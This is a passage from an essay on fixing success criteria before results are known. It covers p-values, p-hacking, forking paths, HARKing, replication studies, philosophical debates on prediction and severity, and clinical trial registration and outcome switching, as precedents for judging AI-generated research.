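# Criteria Fixed Before Results: Preregistration, Registered Reports and Test-First Development as Precedents for Judging AI-Generated Research

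## The problem that criteria fixed in advance are meant to solve

A criterion fixed in advance is a statement of what will count as success or failure, recorded before anyone knows the result. Two scientific practices, preregistration and registered reports, use such criteria, as does test-first development in software engineering. In preregistration, researchers deposit a time-stamped, read-only record of their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before they see the data. A registered report is a journal article whose question and methods pass peer review and earn provisional acceptance before the results exist. In test-first development, a programmer writes an executable test before writing the code that must pass it.

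Researchers and programmers developed these practices for work done by humans, and AI systems now do a growing share of that work. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code over many steps with little human direction. AI-generated research is research in which AI systems do much of a scientist's work, such as forming hypotheses, running analyses and writing up findings. Someone still has to judge the quality of the output, and the older practices are an obvious source of methods. How useful they can be depends on the problem they correct, which in the sciences is largely statistical.

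### P-values and the 5% threshold

Suppose someone suspects a coin of bias, tosses it 100 times and gets 61 heads. A fair coin gives a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 3.5% of the time. That figure is the p-value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability that the chosen test statistic (here, the distance from 50 heads) would be at least as large as its observed value if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. One of those assumptions is the null hypothesis, which is usually that there is no effect, and here is that the coin is fair.

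By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. Sixty-one heads meet that threshold, but sixty, with a p-value of about 0.057, do not. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) traces the convention to two different ideas from the 1920s and 1930s. Ronald Fisher proposed 0.05 as a rough mark of results that deserved further attention. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a decision rule, with its threshold set beforehand, that would limit how often a scientist who followed it would reject a true null hypothesis over the long run, an error called a false positive. The 5% is therefore the rate of false positives the rule allows when the null hypothesis is true, not the chance that a particular finding is wrong. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies covering more than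 15,000 students, researchers, clinicians and statisticians, and found that some people in every group misinterpreted p-values, often by taking them for the probability that a hypothesis is true.

In an ordinary significance test, the threshold is fixed in advance, but the rest of the analysis may not be. Greenland and colleagues point out that the assumptions behind a p-value include some about the analyst's conduct, for example that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. If that assumption fails, a small p-value may reflect only the selection.

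### Many chances at 5%

A single test of a true null hypothesis has a 95% chance of correctly coming out non-significant. If a researcher runs k independent tests, all of true nulls, the chance that every one comes out non-significant is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one false positive is what remains:

1 − 0.95^k

If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five tests and 64% for twenty. Fourteen tests are enough to make a false positive more likely than not. A nutritionist who checks a worthless supplement against twenty unrelated health measures will probably get a false positive on at least one of them.

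Researchers more often get a choice of results from a series of small decisions than from running twenty separate tests and reporting the one that worked. They decide how many people to test, whom to exclude, which measures to combine and what to adjust for. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called these decisions researcher degrees of freedom. Their example is the treatment of outliers in studies of reaction time. In roughly 30 articles from one psychology journal, they found many different rules for discarding responses as too slow, such as dropping the slowest 2.5%, the slowest 10%, those over 1,000 milliseconds or those over 5,000. None of these rules is wrong, so a researcher can defend whichever one produces the better result.

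P-hacking means using this freedom to get below the threshold, by trying analyses until one is significant and reporting that one. A researcher might compare two groups with and without the outliers, then with and without an adjustment for age, and publish the only version with p below 0.05. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) compiled twelve p-hacking strategies in *Big little lies*.

Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect to see how much damage a few such choices could do. They drew 20 random observations for each of two groups and allowed some flexibility in the analysis. They repeated each scenario 15,000 times and counted how often at least one of the available analyses reached significance.

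| What the researcher left open | False positives at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|
| Outcome: two correlated measures, tested separately and as an average | 9.5% |
| Sample size: ten more people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjustment: whether to control for gender or its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Conditions: three run, with any pair or the overall trend reportable | 12.6% |
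| Outcome and sample size | 14.4% |
| Outcome, sample size and adjustment | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The simple formula overstates the false-positive rate in the first row. It would give 14% for three independent tests, but these three overlap, so the rate still rises, only more slowly. With all four choices open, the false-positive rate is 21.5% even at a threshold of 1%.

The choice of sample size looks the most innocent. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at their results before deciding when to stop collecting data. In another simulation, a researcher began with 10 people per group, ran a test after adding each new person to each group, and stopped when the result was significant or each group reached 50. That researcher found an effect 22% of the time.

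Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and detect every true one. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the 900 false hypotheses yield 45 significant results, so 31% of all significant findings are false. With a rate of 60.7%, they yield 546, so 85% of all significant findings are false.

Simmons and colleagues also did this in a real experiment. They reported that 20 undergraduates were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, after hearing "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles than after hearing a control song (p = 0.040). Every statement in the report was true, but it left out that 34 students had taken part, that there was a third song, and that the experimenters had checked the results after roughly every ten participants. It also left out that they had collected many other measures, including students' political orientation and their answers when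 asked for the square root of 100. They adjusted the result for one of the measures, the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33.

This shows how bad things can get, but the evidence on how bad they usually are is milder. Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, text-mined published papers and concluded that p-hacking was widespread, but that its effect seemed weak relative to the real effects under study. They thought it probably did not drastically alter the conclusions that scientists draw from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. This is somewhat reassuring for well-studied questions, but less so for a single new finding.

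### The same problem with only one analysis

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that running and reporting a single, sensible analysis does not make the p-value valid if the researcher chose that analysis after seeing the data.

Gelman and Loken write the data as y, the choices that make up an analysis as φ, and the resulting test as T(y; φ). In a preregistered study, the researcher fixes φ before y arrives. In a fishing expedition, the researcher computes the test for many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think the typical case lies between these two. The researcher runs a single test, T(y; φ(y)), but its details depend on the data, and a different test would have seemed just as natural if the data had come out differently.

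Suppose an effect in either men or women would support a theory. A researcher plots the data for two equal groups, sees a larger gap among the women, and tests only the women. She has run one test, but if chance had made the men's gap larger, she would have tested the men. Her false-positive rate is therefore nearly 10% (1 − 0.95²), the same as if she had run both tests and kept the better one. Real studies involve many more such choices, so one research hypothesis fits dozens of statistical hypotheses. Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when the problems concern health care or the military. The pattern might appear only in men (who are perhaps more ideological) or only in women (who are perhaps more sensitive to context), and there are several ways to sort people on a seven-point scale of party identification.

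Gelman and Loken's main real example is a 2013 paper by Beall and Tracy, which reported that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. In reply to criticism, Beall and Tracy said they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, grounded in earlier work. Gelman and Loken accept this but say it does not settle the matter, because the hypothesis could be tested in more than one way. An effect in red alone, or pink alone, would also have fitted it. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and called this standard practice, but a different paper in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and excluded the rest.

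Gelman and Loken concede that it seems odd to fault researchers for analyses they never ran, but they attribute the oddity to the p-value, which is by definition a claim about data that might have occurred. They have more sympathy for a researcher who says the paper would have been different with different data, because a paper should report what its authors found. That is a reasonable way to do science, but the researcher can then no longer claim that such a result would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, whether or not the order of prediction and result matters in itself. Multiplicity is most dangerous when the signal is weak, and Gelman and Loken add that it would not be a huge problem with large effects, big samples and precise measurement.

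Simmons and colleagues mostly prescribed disclosure. They wanted authors to list every measure and condition, and to report results with and without exclusions and adjustments. The only decision they required in advance was the rule for ending data collection. They rejected correcting the significance threshold for the number of choices, because nobody can say how many choices contributed to a given result. But full disclosure of the analyses a researcher ran still leaves out the ones she would have run if the data had been different. Gelman (2016) made this point in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, responding to the American Statistical Association's statement that valid conclusions require knowing at least how many analyses the researchers conducted, and which. He agreed but said this was not enough. A plan written before the data arrive supplies the missing information,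 provided that it specifies the analysis and not just the hypothesis.

### HARKing and publication bias

Science needs both confirmatory analysis, which tests a hypothesis stated beforehand, and exploratory analysis, which searches data for new hypotheses. HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after results are known", presents exploratory findings as if they were confirmatory. Suppose a team expects a training course to raise everyone's test scores and finds no such effect, but notices an improvement among left-handed students. If the team writes the paper as though it had set out to study left-handed students, readers will mistake the data that suggested the hypothesis for an independent test of it. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* notes that researchers can do this unintentionally, since hindsight makes a result feel expected. The review *Reproducibility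 of science* describes HARKing as very common in cardiovascular research, where the hypothesis in the final paper may be unrelated to the one in the grant application.

Publication bias acts on whole studies, because positive results are more likely to be published than negative ones. For example, several laboratories may test a useless drug, and only the one with a significant result publishes. The formula above applies, with k as the number of laboratories. If twenty test the same false idea, the chance that at least one gets a significant result is 64%, even if each runs a single, properly planned test. *Reproducibility of science* draws on the epidemiologist John Ioannidis to explain that more independent groups in a field can make a false positive more likely, because the lucky group publishes easily and its result comes to dominate.

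### The replication crisis

In the 2010s, researchers began to repeat published studies in bulk, and the results led to the term "replication crisis". The best-known early effort was the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 project in psychology. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects in the replications were about half as large (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*).

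The current estimate for the social and behavioural sciences comes from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. SCORE published its main results in *Nature* in April 2026. Its teams sampled claims from 3,900 papers in 62 journals, in fields from criminology to economics. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that they attempted to replicate findings from 164 papers and succeeded for 49%. A replication counted as successful if its result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. The difference between 36% and 49% is not evidence of improvement, because the two projects sampled different literatures.

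A failed replication does not prove the original finding false either. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, examined the thirteen methods that SCORE had used to judge success and found that, at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often provide too little information for a firm verdict. Methods that pooled each pair and corrected for bias in the original still rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59% to 81% of cases, but the pooled estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original. The evidence that original studies exaggerate effects is therefore stronger than the evidence for any count of false findings. Selection for significance would also produce this exaggeration, because a modest real effect in a small study often reaches significance only when chance has inflated it.

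Another part of SCORE bears more directly on researcher degrees of freedom. For each of 100 papers, at least five independent analysts received the original data and question and chose their own analysis. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect. The conclusions agreed more often, with 74% matching the original, 24% finding no effect or being inconclusive, and 2% pointing the opposite way. So about a quarter of the time, another defensible analysis of the same data would have led to a different conclusion.

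SCORE sampled only papers published between 2009 and 2018. Many journals have since tightened their rules on sharing data and code, and the Center for Open Science acknowledges that newer work might hold up better.

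## Why it should matter that the criterion came first

Two researchers have the same data, which show that people who sleep badly do worse on a memory test, but only if they are over fifty. Both propose the same hypothesis, that poor sleep harms memory in older people. One wrote it down before collecting the data, and the other thought of it while looking at the results. It is not obvious why writing the hypothesis down first should give the first researcher better evidence for it.

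Scientists seem to give extra credit for predictions, since it is otherwise hard to see what a scientist would gain by falsely claiming to have predicted her results. Most scientists would object strongly to that lie, and *State of the field*, a survey of the philosophical debate, cites the view that it would be akin to fabricating data. On another view, it doesn't matter when somebody thought of a hypothesis, because evidence is a relation between the hypothesis and the data.

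### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long debated this question in terms of prediction and accommodation. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. A hypothesis can therefore predict something already known. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein published general relativity, but he seems not to have used it in building the theory, so the theory predicts the anomaly in this sense. The distinction depends on whether the data shaped the hypothesis. Dates are only evidence of that, but they can be very good evidence, since nobody can build a hypothesis from data that do not exist yet.

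Most philosophers now prefer the claim that successful prediction is a sign of something else that supports a hypothesis, though they disagree about what that is. A more extreme position is that only predictions count as support, which Dellsén points out has absurd consequences. Suppose a hypothesis has predicted a hundred results, and someone then adjusts it to fit one more. The new version would have no support, because it was designed to fit all 101 results, while the older, less accurate version would keep all of its support.

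Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher. Someone tosses a coin 99 times and gets what looks like a random sequence. Adel writes down the results as he watches, while Peter correctly predicts all 99 without watching. Both then say that the next toss will be heads. They now have the same theory, a list of 100 results, and the first 99 match the actual tosses. Yet it seems right to give Adel a 50% chance of being correct about the last toss and to bet heavily on Peter. Maher's explanation is that Peter evidently has a reliable method, since the chance of getting his record by luck is 1 in 2^99, whereas Adel's record gives no evidence about the reliability of his method.

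Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. Adel's forecast then seems as good as Peter's, although Adel still only watched the tosses. Lange concluded that fitting a theory afterwards is a problem because it tends to produce arbitrary lists, whose parts are unrelated. Choi adds that an author can make an arbitrary list look orderly by leaving parts out. Suppose a paper reports 20 tosses that alternate perfectly, but the registered plan was for 35. The full run may have had no such pattern until the author dropped the 15 tosses that didn't fit.

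*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) offers an explanation closer to statistical practice. Overfitting means fitting a theory to the accidents of one data set as well as to the pattern beneath them. Suppose someone gives ten plants different amounts of fertiliser, and the true relation between fertiliser and height is a straight line plus random variation. A straight line will miss most of the ten points slightly, while a polynomial with ten adjustable coefficients will pass through all of them exactly, whatever they are. The polynomial's perfect fit is therefore no evidence for it, and it will probably do badly on an eleventh plant.

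Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, or fitting a hypothesis to known data, is defective only when the method fails to guard against overfitting. A researcher can guard against it by penalising each extra coefficient, for example, or by holding back part of the data as a check. P-hacking is overfitting without such a guard, because each optional exclusion or adjustment works like another coefficient but the researcher applies no penalty for it.

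Prediction also has a drawback. Dellsén argues that researchers who have committed to a hypothesis have more motive to manipulate or invent data, because the real results might refute it, than researchers who will fit a hypothesis to whatever they find. Choi replies that a registered plan limits the opportunity for manipulation, but he concedes that invented data is exposed by publishing the raw data, a separate practice that often accompanies preregistration.

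### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severity explains why stating a criterion in advance often matters and why it sometimes does not. A claim that passes a test has passed it severely if it probably would not have passed so well were it false. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, applies this to significance tests. In a properly designed test, a researcher may infer an effect with severity 1 − p. The 61 heads in 100 tosses give a p-value of about 0.035, so the claim that the coin is biased passes with a severity of about 0.965.

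Hidden choices break this link. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (Rubin, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who runs three tests, each at the 5% threshold, and reports only the one that reached significance. The chance of at least one false positive is 14%, so the procedure can guarantee a severity of only 0.86, but a reader who sees only the reported test would assume 0.95.

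But searching through the data does not always do this damage. In Mayo's example, police with no suspect search a DNA database for a match with a crime-scene sample, and use the result to form the hypothesis that a particular person is the criminal. The match is still strong evidence if the search as a whole is unlikely to produce a false match. In a database of a million innocent people, a false-match rate of one in a billion gives about a 0.1% chance of any false match, whereas a rate of one in a million gives a 63% chance. Mayo first came to this view when she searched for a car whose tail fin matched a dent in her 1976 Camaro. She had no candidate in advance, but almost nothing except the right kind of tail fin could have made that dent.

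Lakens (2019), in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science*, argues that researchers should write down and deposit their plans so that other people can evaluate how severely a study tested its claim. If the aim were only to prevent bias, a mental note of the planned analysis would be enough, provided that the researcher remembered it perfectly. Because a successful prediction is more impressive when it is more specific, the plan should state which results would count against the prediction as well as which test to run, a requirement that Lakens thinks researchers often miss.

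On this definition, preregistration does not in itself make a study better. Readers may learn from a well-documented plan that the study could never have been informative, and an unregistered study may still be a severe test if the data could be analysed in only one way.

### The case for a dated plan

Lakens's argument comes down to three premises:

1. Flexible analysis makes a false claim more likely to pass, and so lowers the severity of the test.
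2. Readers of a finished paper usually cannot see how much flexibility the researchers had or used.
3. A dated plan lets readers compare what the researchers intended with what they reported.

If all three are true, a dated plan helps readers judge how much a significant result is worth. The amount at stake depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true and on the power of the studies, which is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. The share of significant findings that are true is

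(π × power) / (π × power + (1 − π) × α)

where π is the share of hypotheses that are true and α is the false-positive rate. The earlier calculation for 1,000 hypotheses assumed that researchers detect every true effect. A power of 80% is a more realistic target. The table compares the nominal 5% error rate with a rate of 30%, which is about what Simmons and colleagues' simulation produced when researchers left outcome, sample size and adjustment open.

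| Of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true | 5% error rate | 30% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses that reach significance | 80 | 80 |
| False hypotheses that reach significance | 45 | 270 |
| Share of significant findings that are true | 64% | 23% |

Flexibility might also help researchers detect real effects, but even if they found all 100, only 27% of the significant findings would be true. The base rate matters more. If half of the hypotheses were true, the share would be 94% without flexibility and 73% with it, so flexibility is most harmful in fields that test unlikely hypotheses.

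Now suppose that half of a field works at each error rate and readers cannot tell which half a paper comes from. Of 475 significant findings from 2,000 hypotheses, 160 are true, so a reader has to give each finding a 34% chance of being true. A reader who could tell the halves apart would give the careful researchers' findings a 64% chance and the others' 23%, even if nobody changed how they worked.

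### Whether flexibility is the real problem

Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, think this concentrates on the wrong thing. They argue that a test is only as informative about a theory as the statistical model is faithful to it, and that better statistical technique does little when the model represents the theory poorly. Suppose psychologists believe that feeling powerful makes people bold, and measure boldness by how fast they press a button. Registering the analysis can control the rate of false positives about button presses, but it cannot make pressing speed a measure of boldness. Szollosi and colleagues also doubt the milder claim that writing a plan nudges researchers towards better theories.

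They are right that a bad theory stays bad when someone preregisters it, but this does not refute the premise about flexibility. A study can fail because its measure is irrelevant or because its result is a fluke, and protection against flukes is still worth having. A theory that determined every detail of the analysis would make a plan redundant, but such theories are rare in the fields where researchers worry most about replication. Choi observes that plausible theoretical reasons are too easy to find in much of social science, as in Gelman and Loken's example, where a theory about political context could justify looking only at men or only at women.

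Part of the disagreement is about what a researcher registers. Ledgerwood, in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, separates directional predictions from analysis plans. A prediction derived from theory clarifies how the hypothesis arose, and an analysis plan clarifies how the researchers produced the evidence, but only the plan directly constrains false positives. *Reply to Ledgerwood* accepts that researchers can register an exploratory study without predictions, but argues that any registered prediction needs an analysis plan, because without one nobody has settled how to evaluate the prediction.

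Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, argue that reformers state some claims too broadly, including that nobody may use the same data twice in an analysis and that exploratory projects imply poor statistical practice. Severity supports both objections, because the DNA search uses its data twice and is sound. This does not show that hindsight is generally as good as foresight. A response on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, *The torture of straw men*, argues that data-dredging differs from foresight in both main schools of statistics.

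Bayesians, who use data to update the probability of a hypothesis, disagree about whether it should matter that the criterion came first. Many of them accept the likelihood principle, which says that the evidence the data provide depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes them. Mayo points out that on this principle it makes no difference whether a researcher planned to stop at 50 participants or stopped there because the result had just become favourable. Stopping for the second reason raises the probability of a misleading conclusion but doesn't change the measured strength of the evidence. She sees a tension between this view and the popular enthusiasm for preregistration. One way to reduce the tension is to treat selective reporting as part of the data, since "the best of twenty results was this large" is much less surprising under the null hypothesis than "the only result was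 this large". However, a reader can make that correction only if they know about the other nineteen results.

Rubin attacks the premise from another direction, by asking which tests belong to a claim. Take the nutritionist who checks a worthless supplement against twenty health measures and reports an effect on blood pressure. If she claims only that the supplement affects blood pressure, Rubin would say that one test bears on the claim and its error rate is 5%, whatever else she tried. He connects this with Karl Popper, who measured the severity of a test by a ratio:

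P(result, given the hypothesis and background knowledge) / P(result, given background knowledge alone)

A result with a probability of 0.9 under the hypothesis and 0.1 without it has a likelihood ratio of 9, even if the researcher hid nineteen other tests. Popper expected scientists to criticise their rivals, but he did not expect individual scientists to be unbiased.

Both error rates are correct, but they apply to different readers. A doctor who cared about blood pressure from the start can use the 5%. Most readers, however, hear about blood pressure only because it was the measure that reached significance, and if the supplement were worthless, they would still hear about some measure 64% of the time. Popper's approach relies on later critics and studies to correct such errors. The replication projects suggest that many exaggerated findings entered the literature before anyone corrected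 them.

### Whether readers need a plan to see it

Even without a preregistered plan, a reader can sometimes spot selection. Choi's example is Daryl Bem's 2011 paper on extrasensory perception, whose nine experiments used such different tests, from erotic pictures to habituation, that a reader may wonder how many others Bem left out. But readers were already suspicious of the subject, and they would be much more likely to miss the same selection in a paper on an ordinary topic.

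According to Maziarz (2026) in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Rubin has also argued that readers need not know when a researcher made each decision if there is other evidence of the researcher's integrity. Researchers can share their data, keep a public notebook, or run a multiverse analysis, which reports the results of all the defensible analyses together. These may suit some work better than a preregistered plan. In the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency*, a scientist who builds computational models of learning and reasoning doubts that preregistration is the right way to make such work transparent.

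Shared data mainly help critics check choices they can reproduce. Lakens imagines a study that fails to find the straight-line relationship its authors registered, but finds a curved one. A reviewer takes the result seriously because she has unpublished data showing the same curve. Then she obtains the study's data and sees eight versions of the outcome measure, only one of which gives a significant curve. She also learns that the authors stopped collecting data earlier than planned, which she could not have known without the plan. A multiverse analysis would also not help with a measure that the authors had deleted from the data file.

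### What happens when the plan changes

A time stamp shows when someone deposited a plan, but by itself it does not show that the data came later. Choi notes that researchers can preregister after they know the results. A plan can also be too vague to rule anything out. Both problems have fairly obvious remedies, such as proof of when data collection began for the first and a more precise plan for the second.

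Rubin also has a deeper objection to deviations. Suppose a researcher registers Student's t-test, which assumes that the two groups have equal variance, finds that they do not, and switches to Welch's t-test, which drops the assumption. The switch is statistically sound, but it makes the choice of test depend on the data, which is Gelman and Loken's problem of forking paths. Other samples would lead to other sensible changes, so nobody can say how many tests the procedure contains or compute its error rate. Rubin concludes that a plan open to deviations does no more to help readers judge how severe a test was than no plan at all. This would hold even for a study that followed its plan exactly, if the researchers would have departed from it with different data. By Rubin's count, about three-quarters of preregistered studies across five fields contained at least one deviation.

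Rubin's argument is a good one against treating the nominal 5% as exact, but its conclusion is too strong. An error rate that nobody can compute may still be close to 5% or very far from it. Student's and Welch's tests compare the same two averages and usually give similar p-values, so switching between them adds little to the error rate, whereas switching to a different outcome measure can add a great deal. Someone who has the plan can see which switch the researchers made. Researchers can also reduce the problem by registering the rule for switching, or by choosing Welch's test from the start. Rubin's argument does not refute the more modest claim in *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* (Nosek and colleagues, 2019) that a plan reduces unnoticed flexibility, and that reporting both the plan and what actually happened takes judgement.

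### Registered studies that contradict one another

Maziarz agrees that an ideal preregistration plan, one that settles every decision in advance, would make the reported p-values accurate. But he argues that the replication crisis would continue, because preregistration changes neither researchers' incentives nor the fragility of their results.

Journals reward novelty, so once a positive finding is published, a study that contradicts it becomes attractive. In some fields, early replications contradict the original more often than chance would explain. Small, defensible changes of method can also alter results. Maziarz cites a study that identified nearly 7,000 ways to analyse one kind of brain-imaging experiment, with substantial variation in the outcomes. He also cites a pooled analysis of 19 social science projects, which found that differences in experimental design affected results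 about as much as differences in analysis did. A plan commits a team to one design and analysis, but another team can commit to different ones.

Maziarz calls the deliberate use of this freedom "pre-hacking". Researchers who know their field can often guess which design will favour the result they want. A drug company can enrol only the patients most likely to benefit, or compare its drug with a sugar pill instead of an active placebo, which imitates the drug's side effects and so may produce a larger response in the comparison group. Each team follows its plan, and the field ends up with careful, registered studies that disagree. Even without pre-hacking, twenty teams that register the same test of a useless treatment should expect one false positive. A complete registry would let readers count the other nineteen results, but the count is less useful when each team has tested something slightly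 different.

Maziarz cites published evidence for his claims about incentives and fragility, but he illustrates pre-hacking with examples and doesn't estimate how common it is. What the contradictory studies claim also matters. A registered trial can be a severe test of whether patients do better on a drug than on a sugar pill. It is a much weaker test of whether the drug's specific action helps them, because they may have guessed from the side effects that they were taking it. Someone who reports the trial as showing the second claim exaggerates the result, even if the trial followed its plan. So a researcher can honestly fix a criterion in advance and still choose one that is too easy to meet for the conclusion drawn. Maziarz suggests testing interventions whose effects are large enough to survive changes of method, reporting many defensible analyses together, and allowing for differences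 between studies when judging whether a finding has replicated.

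## Trial registration in medicine

Medicine has long required dated public plans for many clinical trials. The people running a trial are supposed to enter its main features in a public registry before the first patient enrols. In 2006, the World Health Organization (WHO) set a minimum of 20 items for each entry. The entry must cover the condition, the treatment, who may take part, the sample size, the key secondary outcomes and, most importantly, the primary outcome, according to the systematic review *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023).

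The primary outcome is the main measurement used to judge whether the treatment worked. A trial of a heart drug could measure deaths, heart attacks, hospital admissions or changes in blood pressure, after six months or after five years. Naming one outcome in advance stops researchers from choosing the most favourable later, so the registry entry has to specify the time as well as the measure. In one trial from the review, researchers registered sharpness of vision at six months but published the rate of new short-sightedness over three years.

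Even a complete registry entry leaves some decisions open. Maziarz cites a study of Dutch medical researchers who made some choices without considering any alternative, and so could not have known to register them.

### How registration became a duty

Trial registries began in the 1960s to help doctors recruit patients, and people only later saw them as a remedy for publication bias. The first US law to require registration, the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997, covered trials of experimental drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions. Sheehan (2008), in *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Reporting*, gives the registration deadline as 21 days after approval of the trial's protocol, or full plan. The US National Library of Medicine opened the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, on 29 February 2000. According to Maziarz, it at first collected few details of a trial's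 design and did not collect the primary outcome.

Medical journals supplied a stronger incentive in 2004, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that registration would be a condition of publication. Under the current rule on BMJ's *Trial registration* page, the publisher will not consider a trial that began after 1 July 2005 unless its authors registered it before recruiting anyone.

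A second US law, in 2007, extended the duty to more kinds of trial and required researchers to post summary results, including harms to patients. A null result therefore becomes public even if no journal publishes it. *History, Policies, and Laws*, the registry's own account, lists penalties that include loss of federal grants and fines of up to $10,000 a day. The law does not cover trials without a drug, biological product or device, according to *ClinicalTrials.gov Background*, so a trial of psychotherapy may be covered only by the editors' rule.

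### Fewer successes after 2000

If researchers used to pick their outcomes after seeing the results, registration should reduce the number of successful trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked for this drop in trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). They found 55 large trials, each costing more than $500,000 a year, that tested drugs or dietary supplements against cardiovascular disease in adults. None of the 30 teams that published before 2000 had registered their trial before publication, but all 25 that published later had.

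| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Such a large difference in success rates would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0005). Kaplan and Irvin suspect that the earlier researchers measured many things and reported whichever came out best. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not identify a primary outcome, whereas all the later ones did. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, they could have claimed success in about half of the later trials, close to the earlier rate. Selection could therefore have produced the earlier results, although these figures don't prove that it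 did.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the drop in positive results. The share of trials with a placebo group barely changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), so a shift toward comparisons with established drugs, which are harder to beat than a placebo, is an unlikely cause. Industry sponsors want their products to succeed, so losing them might have reduced the number of positive results, but 23 of the 25 later trials had industry money or donated drugs. A full comparison is impossible because the earlier papers often did not disclose their sponsors. A shortage of good new drugs is also unlikely to explain the drop, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied.

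The trials also changed in what they measured, though a rough sorting of Kaplan and Irvin's list suggests that this does not explain the fall. Ten of the 17 early successes were on intermediate signs such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which are easier to change than death rates. But among trials whose primary outcome was death or a clinical event such as a stroke, 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

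Better standard care is harder to rule out as an explanation for the trend. If patients in both groups already receive effective treatment, a new drug has fewer heart attacks left to prevent. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could account for the trend. They point out that trials against an active treatment had similar results to trials against a placebo, but patients in the placebo trials would also have benefited from better background care. The institute also became more involved in designing its trials. Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000.

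The start dates in Kaplan and Irvin's table also show that 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov launched in 2000. Their teams registered before publication but cannot have used that registry to fix an outcome before they began, though the trials' protocols may have fixed one. Mayor's news report in the *BMJ*, *Transparency rules lead to large fall in positive trial results, analysis finds*, presented the association as causal in its headline, although Kaplan and Irvin had written that their design did not allow causal inferences.

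*Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* compares trials from the same years and finds a much smaller gap. It covers 1,070 randomised trials, of which 222 were registered in advance. Results were positive in 67% of the trials registered in advance and 73% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Teams that register in advance may differ from other teams in many ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of registration either. But it gives no reason to expect positive results to fall from 57% to 8% elsewhere.

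### Checking papers against the record

A registry makes it possible to detect outcome switching, in which researchers drop a registered outcome, add a new one, swap a primary outcome with a secondary one or change the time of measurement. Someone still has to compare the published outcomes with the registered ones. For the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They compared each trial's reported outcomes with its protocol if a version from before the trial was public, and otherwise with its registry entry. All five journals belong to the ICMJE and were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that allows researchers to change outcomes if they declare and explain the change. Goldacre and colleagues therefore counted a declared change as correct reporting.

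Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. Across all 67, researchers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without saying so, an average of 5.4 per trial. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journal about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
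|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
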